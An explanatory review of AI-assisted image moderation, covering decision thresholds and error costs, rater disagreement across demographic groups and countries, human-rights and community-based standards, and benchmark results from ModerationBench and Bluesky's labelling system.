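Engineers can check calibration by counting violations, but they can't learn from those counts how much harm each error does. A wrongful removal hurts the cousin and the people who would have liked to see the dance. A missed violation may hurt viewers, or the woman if she never agreed to the photograph. Weighing one person's loss against another's is a moral judgement, even when an engineer makes it by leaving a default setting alone. A survey could measure how bad people think each error is, but somebody would still have to decide whom to ask.

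The formula can also be used to infer how bad each error is considered relative to the other from a threshold t, since C_FP ÷ C_FN = t ÷ (1 − t). Fatafta told the panel that Meta had lowered its threshold for Arabic content from 85% to 25% during a crisis. If the scores were calibrated, this meant treating a wrongful removal as one third as bad as a missed violation, rather than 5.7 times as bad. That 17-fold change is a large moral decision to make through a software setting, although Meta may never have reasoned in these terms, and incitement can do more damage in a crisis, which would justify some reduction in the threshold.

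In January 2025, Meta moved toward looser enforcement. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the company had been "over-enforcing" its rules and removing too much trivial content and legitimate political debate, according to Keydar and colleagues.

No reasonable threshold can make up for a missing exception. Under the current public rule, a model could correctly give the cousin's photograph a 0.97 probability of breaking the rule, and the system would flag it whether the threshold was 0.2 or 0.8.

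### What the base model absorbed

A platform that puts its rules in the prompt still depends on what the model learned in training. If the pretraining data included a lot of pornography and very few images of ceremonies where women are bare-breasted, the model may associate bare breasts with sex more strongly than the policy text warrants. The developer, who chose the training data, may never have thought about such ceremonies.

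Keydar and colleagues tested this kind of influence with text. They gave Google's Gemini a fixed definition of hate speech and asked it to classify a false claim about Jewish ownership of American television. Gemini labelled the claim hate speech when it had no attribution, "not hate speech" when the researchers added "According to NYT", and hate speech again when they used "According to Steve Bannon", a right-wing political strategist. The definition did not mention sources, so Gemini must have learned to weigh them in training.

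The researchers call this sensitivity systematic, but the article prints only one output for each version, from one model. Still, the test shows that a verdict can depend on a consideration that the written rule leaves out. The verdict on an image could change in the same way, for instance if the cousin's caption credited a museum instead of a relative.

Few companies make such base models. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) reviewed more than 200 academic papers for a report on the human rights risks of moderation by language models. *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, ECNL's summary of that work, argues that most platforms use ready-made models, so a handful of models shape public debate with almost no democratic accountability. The report's author, Marlena Wisniak, told the panel that if a developer defines some content as terrorist, that definition will carry over to every platform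 using the model, unless the platform explicitly retrains it. ECNL adds that protest and dissent are often underrepresented in the training data. Wisniak thinks even well-meaning platforms will therefore make errors on such material, because it is exceptional by definition.

These arguments are about risk, and ECNL's summary gives no error rates for them. ECNL also sees good uses for the models, such as helping human reviewers, explaining decisions and speeding up appeals. For the cousin, a model that spots a possible ceremony and escalates the photograph would be much more useful than one that removes it, though somebody would still have to define what counts as a sign of a ceremony.

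### What language models do to written rules

Legal theorists distinguish rules, which settle in advance what counts as a violation, from standards, which leave the main decision to whoever applies them. "Do not drive above 50 mph" is a rule, and "Do not drive at an unreasonable speed" is a standard. A standard gives more power than a rule does to the people who enforce it, and less to the people who write it.

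Facebook's hate-speech policy has become more rule-like. Keydar and colleagues counted about 50 words in 2011, 300 in 2018 and 1,600 at the end of 2024, when it included definitions, examples and exceptions. A 2025 revision cut it to roughly 1,300. The researchers argue that enforcement, meanwhile, has become less rule-like. Keyword lists applied rules literally, and older classifiers stayed close to human labels, but a language model weighs many features of a post and its context at once, much as a judge applies a standard. Discretion thus moves from the people who draft the policy to the model and the people who build it.

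The researchers call this way of deciding "rules by the millions". The model has learned a vast number of small patterns that each work like a rule, and it combines them with weights that nobody can readily inspect. Its decisions are as flexible as those made under a standard, but they come without the reasons a judge would give. Fine-tuning a model to follow the policy very literally would reduce its discretion, but the researchers warn that it would also reduce the sensitivity to context that made language models attractive.

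The argument is strongest where the instructions are vague. One example the researchers give is a tutorial prompt for finding "hate speech" that doesn't define the term, which would give any judge wide discretion. A prompt containing Meta's full policy leaves less discretion, but experiments are needed to measure how closely models follow it.

Human reviewers also use discretion, but the decisions are divided among thousands of them, so one may remove a photograph of the dance and another may leave it up. A single model is likely to treat similar photographs alike. That is fairer in one sense, but it also means that an unwritten preference in the model affects every community with a similar custom.

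Oversight has not caught up with this change. Keydar and colleagues say that outside bodies mostly examine the wording of policies, although the EU's Digital Services Act also covers enforcement. In one early case, Facebook told the Oversight Board that it was irrelevant whether software or a person had removed the post. If the researchers are right, this distinction is one of the more important facts about a removal because it shows whose discretion was involved.

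### One global standard based on human rights

In his 2018 report, Kaye argued that platforms should take their standards from human rights law. National laws don't suit a company that wants common rules for users in many countries, and the companies' own norms are vague and vary with their business models. Human rights law offers a shared vocabulary and gives companies a stronger basis for refusing government demands to censor. *The "Limits" of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation* (Di Stefano, 2024) calls the report a turning point.

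The main text is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that 170 states had ratified when Kaye wrote. It binds states, and the UN principles that extend human rights responsibilities to companies are voluntary. Under Article 19, a restriction on expression must meet three conditions:

- Legality: the rule is public, and precise enough for people to know what it forbids.
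- Legitimacy: the rule protects the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- Necessity and proportionality: the restriction protects that interest and puts the least possible burden on expression.

The removal of the cousin's photograph is difficult to justify under these tests. The ban is clear, but the exception is confidential. Protecting the woman's privacy is a legitimate aim. Meta also cites viewers' sensitivities, but that aim is more doubtful. It would have to count as protecting public morals, and the UN Human Rights Committee has said that limits on that ground must not derive exclusively from a single tradition. A total ban is also hard to call necessary if the woman agreed to the photograph and a warning would satisfy sensitive viewers. The Oversight Board found the ban disproportionate in its ruling on the real posts.

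In *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, Evelyn Douek (2021), a legal scholar who shares many of Kaye's aims, doubts that human rights law can settle the cases that matter most. Douek argues that this law adds little where everyone agrees, since Facebook should not need a treaty to know that incitement to genocide is wrong. In hard cases, treaties leave gaps, courts differ, and many states have formally opted out of parts of the provisions on speech. A company can then claim to follow human rights law, change very little, and gain respectability it hasn't earned.

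Upload filters check an image before anyone else can see it. Dvoskin (2019), in *Why International Human Rights Law Cannot Replace Content Moderation*, finds that the European and Inter-American human rights systems take contradictory positions on restrictions before publication, such as these filters. Article 19 is compatible with both positions, so a platform can't use it to choose between them.

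Kaye, whom Douek quotes, answers that companies can draw on ample case law from regional courts, national courts and UN bodies. But more case law doesn't help much when the courts disagree. A better reply is that the three tests improve the process even when they don't determine the result. They require a company to publish its rule, name the interest the rule protects and explain why a milder measure wouldn't work. Douek accepts that this is a large part of what human rights law offers, and suggests that it may be the "least-worst option".

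The Oversight Board's experience supports both. Its members applied the same tests to one of the pictures and split over whether it should stay up, as Douek's argument would predict. They also published their reasons, so outsiders can see that they disagreed about whether the woman had implicitly consented and whether the picture misrepresented her culture.

### Standards set by country or community

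The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, whom Douek quotes, saw "very little to say in favor of a single global rule for Internet speech". They argued that democracies have different speech laws because their peoples differ in culture, history and tastes, and that those differences deserve respect. Policy-conditioned moderation makes this position more practical, since a platform can put a different policy in the prompt for each country.

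The strongest reason to resist national standards is that a country's government or majority usually sets them. Kaye describes laws against "extremism" that leave the word undefined and so let officials press companies to remove whatever they dislike. A national standard can also be worse for minorities than a global one. If most people in the dancer's country consider bare breasts indecent, a national rule would remove the photograph, whereas a global rule with an exception for ceremonies would keep it.

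Defenders can answer by choosing smaller communities. Kaye himself recommended that companies consult a geographically diverse range of Indigenous groups about nudity. On the panel that Digital Watch reports, Wisniak described community-led models that she said perform comparably to the big developers' larger systems. Julia Hörnle, a professor of internet law, asked from the audience whether community moderation could handle the legal analysis that some cases require.

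Even with smaller communities, the platform has to decide whose standard governs the picture, because the dancer, her cousin and a viewer abroad may belong to three different ones. The dancer may also disagree with her own community. If elders welcome the photograph as a record of the ceremony but she wants it taken down, a community standard could override the person with the most at stake.

### Choice by each user

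Another answer is to let each person decide what to see. Meta justifies its nudity rule partly by the sensitivity of some viewers, and a personal setting would deal with that concern without removing the picture for everyone else. Each user would choose how much weight the formula gives to each kind of error. Someone who hates to miss things could set the threshold at 0.8, and someone who dislikes nudity could set it at 0.2. Meta's warning labels already give viewers a limited choice of this kind.

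But a filter protects only the person who uses it. If the woman never agreed to the photograph, it doesn't help her that some strangers filter it out. Nor do filters help people attacked by a mob that a post incited. Children need some protection that doesn't depend on their own settings.

Supporters can limit the proposal to images that harm only unwilling viewers and keep a common rule for everything else. This seems sensible for much nudity and gore, but it still requires a common decision about which images harm only viewers. That decision can be hard, as with the picture of the dance, which raises questions of both taste and consent.

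Personal settings let users move the threshold, but other people have already chosen the categories, written the definitions, labelled the examples and trained the base model. A user who wants to see nudity in ceremonies but not in pornography can't choose that if the platform offers a single "nudity" switch. The company also chooses the default, which applies to everyone who never opens the settings.

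### Whether neutral rules are neutral

A ban on visible female nipples has the same wording for every user. Critics argue that it restricts most women very little, while women who customarily go bare-breasted can't post ordinary pictures of their own lives. In the critics' view, the rule applies one culture's association between breasts and sex as if it were universal.

Kaye reports similar complaints that inconsistent enforcement of rules on hate and harassment penalises minorities while "reinforcing the status of dominant or powerful groups". Many feminist and anti-racist writers go further, arguing that civility norms suit people who already hold power, because angry speech from the people they exclude looks like abuse while politely worded bigotry passes. Training can spread such norms widely. EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* quotes a warning from the African Commission on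 Human and Peoples' Rights and other international bodies that biased data and opaque training risk the "erasure of linguistic and cultural diversity".

One fair objection is that every rule comes from some tradition and burdens some people more than others. A ban on pictures of animal sacrifice would most burden the religions that practise it, but that doesn't show that the ban is wrong. Rules that depended on who is posting would also carry risks. A system would have to infer a user's ethnicity or religion, or ask for it, and could guess wrongly, reward impostors or expose dissidents.

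The nudity rule also has a defence based on consent rather than prudishness. Outsiders have long photographed Indigenous women and circulated the pictures without asking them. Meta says it removes sexual imagery by default partly to stop people sharing it without consent, and in the real cases it cited doubts about whether the women had consented.

That defence is a good reason to check for consent, but it fits poorly with Meta's other exceptions. A woman starving in a famine is hardly better able to consent than a dancer at a public ceremony, yet Meta allows adults to see her photograph. Meta could reasonably say that evidence of an atrocity matters more than a picture of a dance, but that is a judgement about whose pictures are important, and people from the dancer's community might well judge differently.

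To judge whether a rule is fair, it is useful to ask whom it burdens, whether those people had any say in it, and whether an exception would greatly burden others. The rule's origin can't settle the question. Researchers can also test the charge against neutral rules. If it is right, people from different groups should disagree about the same images in consistent ways, and a model trained on one group's judgements should make more errors on images from the others.

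## How far people disagree about which images are harmful

People from different groups disagree about images in fairly consistent ways, but members of the same group disagree with each other almost as much. Most of the evidence comes from rating studies, in which researchers show the same items to many people and compare the scores. Few of these studies used pictures. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reviewed 1,062 candidate safety datasets and found only eight that record both the raters' demographics and the countries they come from. Six contain text, and two contain pictures from image generators. Researchers have also collected judgements of memes country by country and moral ratings of photographs, mostly to train or test models.

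### A thousand contested pictures

Google's DIVE is the picture dataset with the most ratings. To build it, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 people living in the US or the UK. They fell into 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities (Black, East Asian, Latinx, South Asian and White). The dataset has 1,000 generated pictures, each paired with its prompt, such as "beautiful secretary" or "people being taken by a tornado". Each person saw about 50 pairs and rated, from 0 to 4, how harmful they found the picture and how harmful they thought other people would find it. Each pair received about 32 ratings.

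Inter-rater agreement in DIVE was only 0.24, but Rastogi and colleagues had deliberately chosen prompt-image pairs that people were likely to disagree about. They started from a public collection of images that participants in a challenge had submitted as unsafe and that five raters trained in safety policy had then checked. They first took the pairs on which the submitter and the five raters were most evenly split. All six had called the image unsafe in 44% of the original collection, but in only 5.5% of DIVE.

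Selection of this kind lowers agreement even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose two raters judge 100 images. They both flag 40, both pass another 40, and split on the remaining 20, with each rater flagging ten. They agree on 80% of images, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.6. If a researcher drops half of each group on which the raters agreed, they agree on 67% of the remaining images and kappa falls to 0.33. DIVE's figure therefore describes agreement on hard cases, and agreement on ordinary uploads could be quite different.

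### How much the group matters

Women rated the pictures as slightly more harmful than men did. When a woman and a man of the same age band and ethnicity each rate a picture on the same topic, the probability that the woman gives the higher score for harm to herself is 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest gap between ethnic groups was between Black and White raters, at 0.57. Between the youngest and oldest raters there was almost no difference, at 0.503.

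When people judged how harmful *others* would find the picture, the gaps shrank to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for Black and White raters. People apparently differ more in what upsets them than in what they expect to upset others. A platform that asks its labellers how harmful others would find an image will see less of the difference between groups.

Raters agreed only slightly more with members of their own demographic group than with other raters. Black raters agreed with one another at 0.26 and with everyone else at 0.23. For women the figures were 0.25 and 0.24. The highest agreement reported within any group was 0.33, among Black raters aged 18 to 27. Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that age, gender and ethnicity together accounted for about 9% of the variation in how strict individual raters were.

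Small average differences between groups can still change the verdict on particular pictures. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly drawing five raters from one group and five from everyone else, as a company with a small labelling budget might. They counted the pictures that one panel's average score would flag and the other's would pass. Of the 450 pairs about bias, Black, Latinx and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of other people usually passed, or about 6% of an already contested set. In 17 cases, White panels tended to miss bias that the others flagged.

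This gives some support to critics who say that one group's standards can be mistaken for neutral ones. But it also suggests that a platform can't represent a group by hiring one or two of its members, because other members might easily answer differently.

### What raters saw in the same picture

In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed the 5,372 comments that two thirds of the DIVE raters left. Some of the disagreement was about what the picture showed. One prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man. Twenty-eight raters marked the result as violent and four as not harmful, and several commented that viewers who had not read the prompt would mistake the paint for blood. Raters also disagreed about distorted faces, a common fault in generated images. Some treated them as a technical defect, while one thought a distorted face was "indicative of pain".

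Raters also differed in what they judged. Although instructed to give priority to the image, many judged the prompt too, and one wrote that the image was not harmful "but the prompt definitely is". A low agreement score therefore reflects both these differences and moral disagreement. Ordinary uploads would have fewer mangled faces, but their captions could divide people much as the prompts did.

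Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the comments using moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into a few kinds, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. About a quarter expressed some moral concern. Pictures that prompted comments about care (protecting people from harm) or purity (avoiding degradation) got higher harm scores, and raters agreed slightly less about how harmful they were.

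Women gave higher scores than men, and the difference hardly changed when the researchers removed all 350 pairs that were sexual or about gender. The fact that the sexual pictures mostly showed women therefore doesn't seem to explain the difference. Removing 200 pairs about race and nationality had equally little effect on the difference between White raters and the rest.

### Trained raters and guard models on the same pictures

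Rastogi and colleagues compared these opinions with three conventional verdicts on the same pairs. The trained policy raters, by majority vote, labelled 24% of the pairs unsafe, LlavaGuard labelled 34% unsafe, and ShieldGemma 2 labelled 25% unsafe. All three verdicts were "safe" for 51% of the pairs and "unsafe" for only 9%. If the verdicts had been unrelated, those figures would have been about 38% and 2%, so there was some agreement beyond chance, mainly on sexually explicit pictures.

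The policy raters and both models passed 307 of the 450 pairs about bias, so they missed much of the bias that the 637 raters saw. The researchers suggest that current safety evaluations miss harms that diverse raters can catch. They may be right, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. ShieldGemma 2 has no policy on bias, so its misses follow from Google's choice of categories. The selection of pairs put the policy raters at a disadvantage, because in 366 of the 1,000 pairs the person who submitted the picture had called it unsafe and all five policy raters had disagreed. The benchmark was also rather strict, because it used the higher of each rater's two harm scores.

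LlavaGuard's misses are better evidence, since it does have a category for hate and its verdicts weren't used in the selection. But a picture can be a stereotype without breaking a rule against hate. When an image generator produced a provocatively posed woman for "A secretary sitting on the table", 18 raters marked it as a stereotype. Few platforms would remove it for that reason, and a better classifier wouldn't settle whether they should, since that is a question about the policy.

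The researchers also tried to make a model answer as members of each group would. They gave the rating task to a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters and compared its scores with people's using Kendall's tau. This correlation is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.024 when the prompt didn't describe a rater, and 0.23 when it told the model to take the perspective of someone of a given gender, ethnicity and age. If we ignore ties, the model put about 51% of picture pairs in the same order as people did without the description, and about 62% with it.

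The demographic description may not explain the improvement. The prompts with a description also explained that 0 meant safe and 4 very unsafe, and the plain prompt did not. A fairer test would have added that explanation to the plain prompt. It would also help to know whether a description of a woman predicts women's ratings better than a description of a man does. Adding examples of ratings to the prompt did not help. With text, Saakyan and colleagues found that language models could not reliably replace raters from different cultures.

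### Differences between countries

In the DIVE data, a rater's cultural background explained no further difference in ratings once Saakyan and colleagues had accounted for age, gender and ethnicity. But all the raters lived in one of two countries, so the data are a poor test of whether culture matters. The studies that compared more countries used only text, not images.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate the offensiveness of English-language social media comments from 0 to 4. Average scores ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and in the region that includes China, Japan and Vietnam to 1.19 in Arab countries, and 25 of the 28 pairs of regions differed significantly. But region explained only 0.7% of the variation in scores and country 2.9%, while differences between individuals explained 39.5%. Two people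 from the same country may well differ more in their scores than the averages of two countries do.

Everyone in the study was fluent in English, so the study may understate the differences between countries. Raters in China gave the lowest scores, and an unusually large share of them were between 30 and 50 years old, but the regional differences remained when the researchers excluded China.

The participants also filled in a questionnaire about their moral values. People who valued care more than their compatriots did gave higher scores, by 0.14 for each point on the questionnaire's five-point scale. The increase for purity was 0.05. A country's average on either value had no significant effect of its own. Davani and colleagues conclude that care and purity partly account for the regional differences. The study measured values and ratings at the same time, so it can't show that the values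 caused the ratings, but the same two concerns stood out in the comments on DIVE's pictures.

The researchers compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a commercial tool that rates the toxicity of text. The scores agreed best with majorities in Latin America and the Arab countries, and they matched North American majorities poorly enough to worry the researchers. This result goes against the common assumption that moderation software reflects American taste. The researchers suggest it may be because companies recruit many of their labellers in poorer countries.

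Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, asked about kinds of content instead of particular posts. About 200 Facebook users in each of eight countries read short descriptions of violations, in their own language and without pictures. For each description, they said how much they would fine the person who posted the content and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The descriptions covered 66 kinds of harm, and each person rated half of them.

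No two countries ranked the 66 harms identically. The correlation between two countries' rankings ranged from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. Countries mostly agreed about the worst harms and the mildest, such as clickbait, and disagreed about those in between. For 18 of the harms, at least two countries' ranks were 33 or more places apart.

Image moderation deals with several of the disputed harms every day. With 1 as the most severe rank, sexual content had a median rank of 21.5 in Egypt and 43.5 in Vietnam. Violence had a median rank of 23 in the US and 46 in the Philippines. A single priority order for human review would therefore suit some countries much better than others. However, only about 100 people per country rated each harm, and a national average can hide a lot of disagreement.

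Thresholds based on these answers would depend heavily on which measure of harm was used. The formula C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN) needs a measure of how bad a missed violation is. In the American answers, images of child exploitation scored about 15 times as high as clickbait on one measure, but only 1.9 times as high on a five-point scale of how upsetting the content was. If wrongly removing any post is four times as bad as missing one piece of clickbait, the threshold for clickbait is 0.8. The threshold for child exploitation images would then be 0.21 by the first measure and 0.68 by the second.

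Neither ratio is very reliable. The researchers rescaled each person's sums so that the lowest became zero, which exaggerates ratios, while a five-point scale doesn't let people rate one thing as vastly worse than another. The researchers also didn't ask participants how bad a wrongful removal would be. The order in which people rank harms is more useful than the apparent distances between them.

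### What people want platforms to remove

Opinion surveys measure more directly what people want platforms to do. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed people in ten countries a post that called its targets "filthy animals" and demanded their punishment. Of 13,475 respondents, 72% wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account, 21% preferred a warning label or reduced reach, and 7% wanted no action. Support for removal or suspension ranged from 56% in the US to 82% in France. Responses were similar whether the post attacked people for their ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation.

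Divisions within countries were about as large as those between them. In both Sweden and the US, support for removal or suspension was 31 percentage points higher among people who put protection from harm first than among those who put free speech first. This gap is wider than the one between France and the US. In most of the countries, people on the political right were also less likely to want removal. A separate policy for each country would not resolve these disagreements.

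The survey used one extreme post, and people usually agree most about extreme cases. The same research project also asked more general questions. According to *Oxford study reveals support for online content moderation over freedom of speech* (2025), an article in Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, 79% of all respondents and 63% of American respondents wanted platforms to remove incitement to violence. *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with more varied posts, in which 2,622 Germans and Americans each judged eight mock-ups. The type and severity of the message affected their judgements more than its context did.

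Whether Americans or Germans are more permissive varies between surveys. In the ten-country survey, 73% of Germans wanted the hateful post removed or its author suspended, 17 points more than in the US. But *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey on moderating the output of AI systems, found stronger support among Americans than among Germans for measures on safety and bias. A single strictness level for each country would therefore be wrong for at least one of these cases.

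All of these surveys were about messages or general principles, so they are weak evidence of what people want done with a particular photograph.

### What a majority label loses

Developers often combine several people's ratings into one label by majority vote, which can hide disagreement between groups. In an invented example, seven raters from group A and three from group B look at four pictures. The table gives the number who flag each picture.

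| Picture | Group A (7) | Group B (3) | Total | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday snapshot | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 | Acceptable |
| Caricature of group B | 1 | 3 | 4 of 10 | Acceptable |
| Surgery in progress | 3 | 1 | 4 of 10 | Acceptable |
| Execution | 7 | 3 | 10 of 10 | Violating |

The caricature gets the same label as the holiday snapshot, although four people objected to the caricature and nobody objected to the snapshot. Storing the share of people who flagged each image would distinguish these two, but the caricature and the surgery would both be recorded as 40%. People within each group disagree about the surgery, whereas the disagreement about the caricature is between the groups, and only a record of who gave each rating preserves that difference. If the group sizes were reversed, the caricature would probably count as violating.

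A model that learned these labels perfectly would score 100% on a test that used them. Its recall would be 100% for images that most of group A considers violating, but 50% for images that most of group B considers violating, because it would flag the execution and miss the caricature. Readers could not detect this difference from the overall score.

Real ratings contain similar cases. Saakyan and colleagues describe a text comment that called something about the Roman Catholic Church "disgusting". None of the eight raters from more secular countries found it harmful, but all five from more traditional ones did, so a majority vote would pass it by eight to five. They sorted the DIVE raters into four cultural groups by similar criteria, and estimated that 13.9% of the pictures were rated unsafe by exactly one group. This estimate is generous, because they counted any score above zero as unsafe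 and accepted groups of only three raters, so chance must account for some of the cases. Across all the datasets they studied, a stricter cut-off reduced the share from roughly 10% to about 3%.

People outside a targeted group sometimes rate posts about it as more harmful than its members do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared ratings of text by members of the targeted group with ratings by outsiders. Outsiders underestimated the harm in posts about Asian people, but gave higher toxicity ratings than group members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. A majority of outsiders can therefore get posts removed even when members of the targeted group find them harmless.

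### From a rating to a removal

People can rate an image as harmful without wanting it removed. Someone might give a photograph of a starving child 4 out of 4 for harm and still think that everybody should see it. The DIVE raters did not have to say what a platform should do with a picture, and their answers did not cause any posts to be removed. They received $22.50 for a session that took 37 minutes on average, whereas a moderator works through a queue for months, under a written policy, and makes decisions that may be appealed.

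Written rules probably reduce disagreement. Davani and colleagues gave half of their participants a definition of extremely offensive language, and the differences between regions were smaller in that half, though still significant. On DIVE's contested pairs, about four of the five policy raters typically agreed, partly because they had only three answers to choose from and because the selected set included many pairs that all five had passed. Neither result shows how the 637 DIVE raters would have decided if they had been trained and given a policy.

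Counting ratings also can't establish which are right, because the reason for a rating matters more than the number of people who gave it. A rater who mistakes paint for blood has made an error that others can correct. Group B's raters may recognise an insult in the caricature that group A's have never come across, which would be a good reason to give group B's view more weight. The five people who objected to the comment about the Church may have understood it but disliked criticism of their religion.

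A platform could avoid choosing between groups by flagging every picture that any group finds harmful, but Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the group that objects could lead to censorship. If ten groups each objected to a different 2% of pictures, the platform would flag 20% of all pictures, and each group would consider most of those flags wrong.

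## Tests of whether models follow a platform's written rules

Early benchmarks could not test whether a model follows a platform's rules, because they weren't based on any. The Hateful Memes Challenge of 2020 covered only hate speech in memes. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that it showed harm can depend on how a picture and its words interact. UnsafeBench, from 2025, covered more kinds of harm, but only in pictures without the posts around them. Its labels followed its makers' own definitions, so Google had to relabel the images before testing ShieldGemma 2 on them.

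Platform rules are also much longer than a benchmark's list of harms. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* counts the words in four platforms' policies:

| Platform | Total | Detailed rules | Reasons and principles | Label descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26,298 | 21,288 | 3,156 | 1,854 |
| TikTok | 10,643 | 5,840 | 1,993 | 2,810 |
| X | 9,412 | 6,321 | 2,668 | 423 |
| Bluesky | 3,014 | 1,198 | 1,574 | 242 |

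The same work introduces ModerationBench, a set of about 4,000 real posts from Bluesky. Bluesky's policy is the shortest of the four, so a model that follows it well might still follow Meta's less well, which is nearly nine times as long.

### How Bluesky labels posts

Bluesky usually labels a post instead of removing it. Depending on the label, the app hides the post, puts a warning over it or shows the label with the post. Users can change most of these settings or add labelling services run by other people. Bluesky also publishes its labels as a public stream, so outsiders can check them.

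Bluesky applied 16.49 million labels in 2025, 95% of them automatically (Bluesky, 2026). It sends every uploaded picture to Hive, a company whose classifier returns 128 scores between 0 and 1 for visual classes such as "very bloody". Bluesky's Automod program then compares some of the scores with fixed thresholds. In the published version of the code, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggers the "self-harm" label, and a sexual-activity score of 0.90 or more triggers "porn". Staff apply the labels "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" by hand.

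In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) found that the median "porn" label arrived 5.5 seconds after the post and the median "rude" label after 8.4 days. They also judged 1,000 labelled posts and agreed that 84% deserved a label. They agreed about all 111 posts labelled "porn" but only 51% of those labelled "rude". The researchers read replies without the surrounding conversation, which Bluesky's staff may have seen, so some of the labels they rejected may have been correct.

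Other errors came from judging a picture by its appearance. One group of posts labeled "self-harm" contained an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back, shared to protest the erasure of the history of slavery.

To see what the software misses, Singh and colleagues took 336 labelled posts with a single picture and found the most similar unlabelled post for each. When they ran Automod on the unlabelled posts, it flagged 47. They judged another 36 to be unsafe. In 22 of these, a relevant Hive score was at least 0.55 but below Bluesky's threshold. In the other 14, the high scores were all in classes that Automod ignores, such as "cleavage", "shirtless" men and "suggestive" images.

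The researchers treat both groups as failures of a brittle system. That is fair for a picture of self-harm that narrowly misses the threshold. But Bluesky may have decided that cleavage didn't need a label. In that case the researchers and the company disagree about what is indecent, and a better classifier wouldn't resolve that.

### What is in ModerationBench

An overlapping team built ModerationBench from posts that Bluesky users made between March and December 2025. It has four sets of about 1,000 posts each:

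- Random posts are a uniform sample of everything public. People judged 2.7% of them unsafe.
- Moderated posts carry a Bluesky label, in equal numbers for nine labels. People judged 83.7% unsafe.
- Near-moderated posts are unlabelled posts that closely resemble the moderated ones. The researchers picked them by computer from a pool of 40 million, and people judged 34.6% unsafe.
- Safe posts come from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. People judged none of them unsafe.

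"Unsafe" here means only that one of Bluesky's labels fits the post. An artistic nude counts as unsafe even though Bluesky allows it and shows it by default.

The researchers provided the human labels themselves. After a trial run on 100 posts, they wrote a codebook for difficult cases such as artistic nudity and political criticism. Two of them then labelled every post, and a third settled most of the remaining disagreements. The two labellers' agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.81, but they were colleagues who had discussed the rules together. No expert moderators took part, and Bluesky doesn't publish its instructions to staff, so its own moderators might have labelled some posts differently.

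*ModerationBench* also can't show whether a model treats groups differently. In its dataset card, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) warn against using it for that purpose, because the labels don't systematically record who made a post or whom it targets.

### Results on random posts

The researchers gave each model Bluesky's full policy with every post. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached an F1 of 0.60 on the random posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Bluesky's system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12, while Gemini had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67.

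People had judged 27 of the 1,000 random posts unsafe. The published scores fit a slightly smaller set of 988 posts with 24 unsafe ones, probably because the researchers left out videos. Converted back into posts, the results are:

| System | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed unsafe posts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 16 | 13 | 8 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (Google, open weights) | 16 | 22 | 8 | 0.52 |
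| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba, open weights) | 15 | 19 | 9 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 14 | 31 | 10 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's system | 3 | 0 | 21 | 0.22 |

At the same rates, among 1,000 posts with 27 unsafe ones, Gemini would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 15. Bluesky's system would correctly flag three and wrongly flag none.

Gemini's F1 score is nearly three times that of Bluesky's system, but each made 21 mistakes. Gemini wrongly flagged 13 posts and missed 8, while all of the mistakes by Bluesky's system were missed posts. Gemini is therefore better only if missing a post is worse than wrongly flagging one. The other three models each made more than 21 mistakes.

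The sample also has only 24 unsafe posts, so the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 47% to 82% for Gemini and from about 4% to 31% for Bluesky. Gemini clearly finds more of the unsafe posts than Bluesky does, but the sample is too small to establish which of the four models finds the most.

The overall comparison makes Bluesky's image moderation look worse than it was. Singh and colleagues report that Bluesky's system caught 6 of the 27 unsafe posts in the full random sample, which included videos. All six were among the 10 posts of the kinds that software labels, mostly sexual or graphic pictures. The other 17 called for labels such as "rude", which staff usually apply only after a user's report. The file counts in *ModerationBench* show only 320 pictures and videos for the 1,000 random posts, so most posts had neither. The models' lead may therefore come more from catching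 unreported rude text than from catching unsafe pictures.

The scores on the other sets are less informative than they look. On the moderated posts, all four models reached an F1 of 0.92, but a system that flagged everything would have scored 0.91. On the near-moderated posts, they scored between 0.77 and 0.83, well above the 0.51 for flagging everything. Bluesky scored zero on these posts only because the researchers had chosen ones it hadn't labelled. None of the four models flagged any of the safe posts.

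### Written rules or past decisions

The researchers also varied how much of the policy the models received. With only the label descriptions, the models flagged far more random posts than people did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved how often they flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%. Adding the reasons behind the policy also helped some models, but less consistently.

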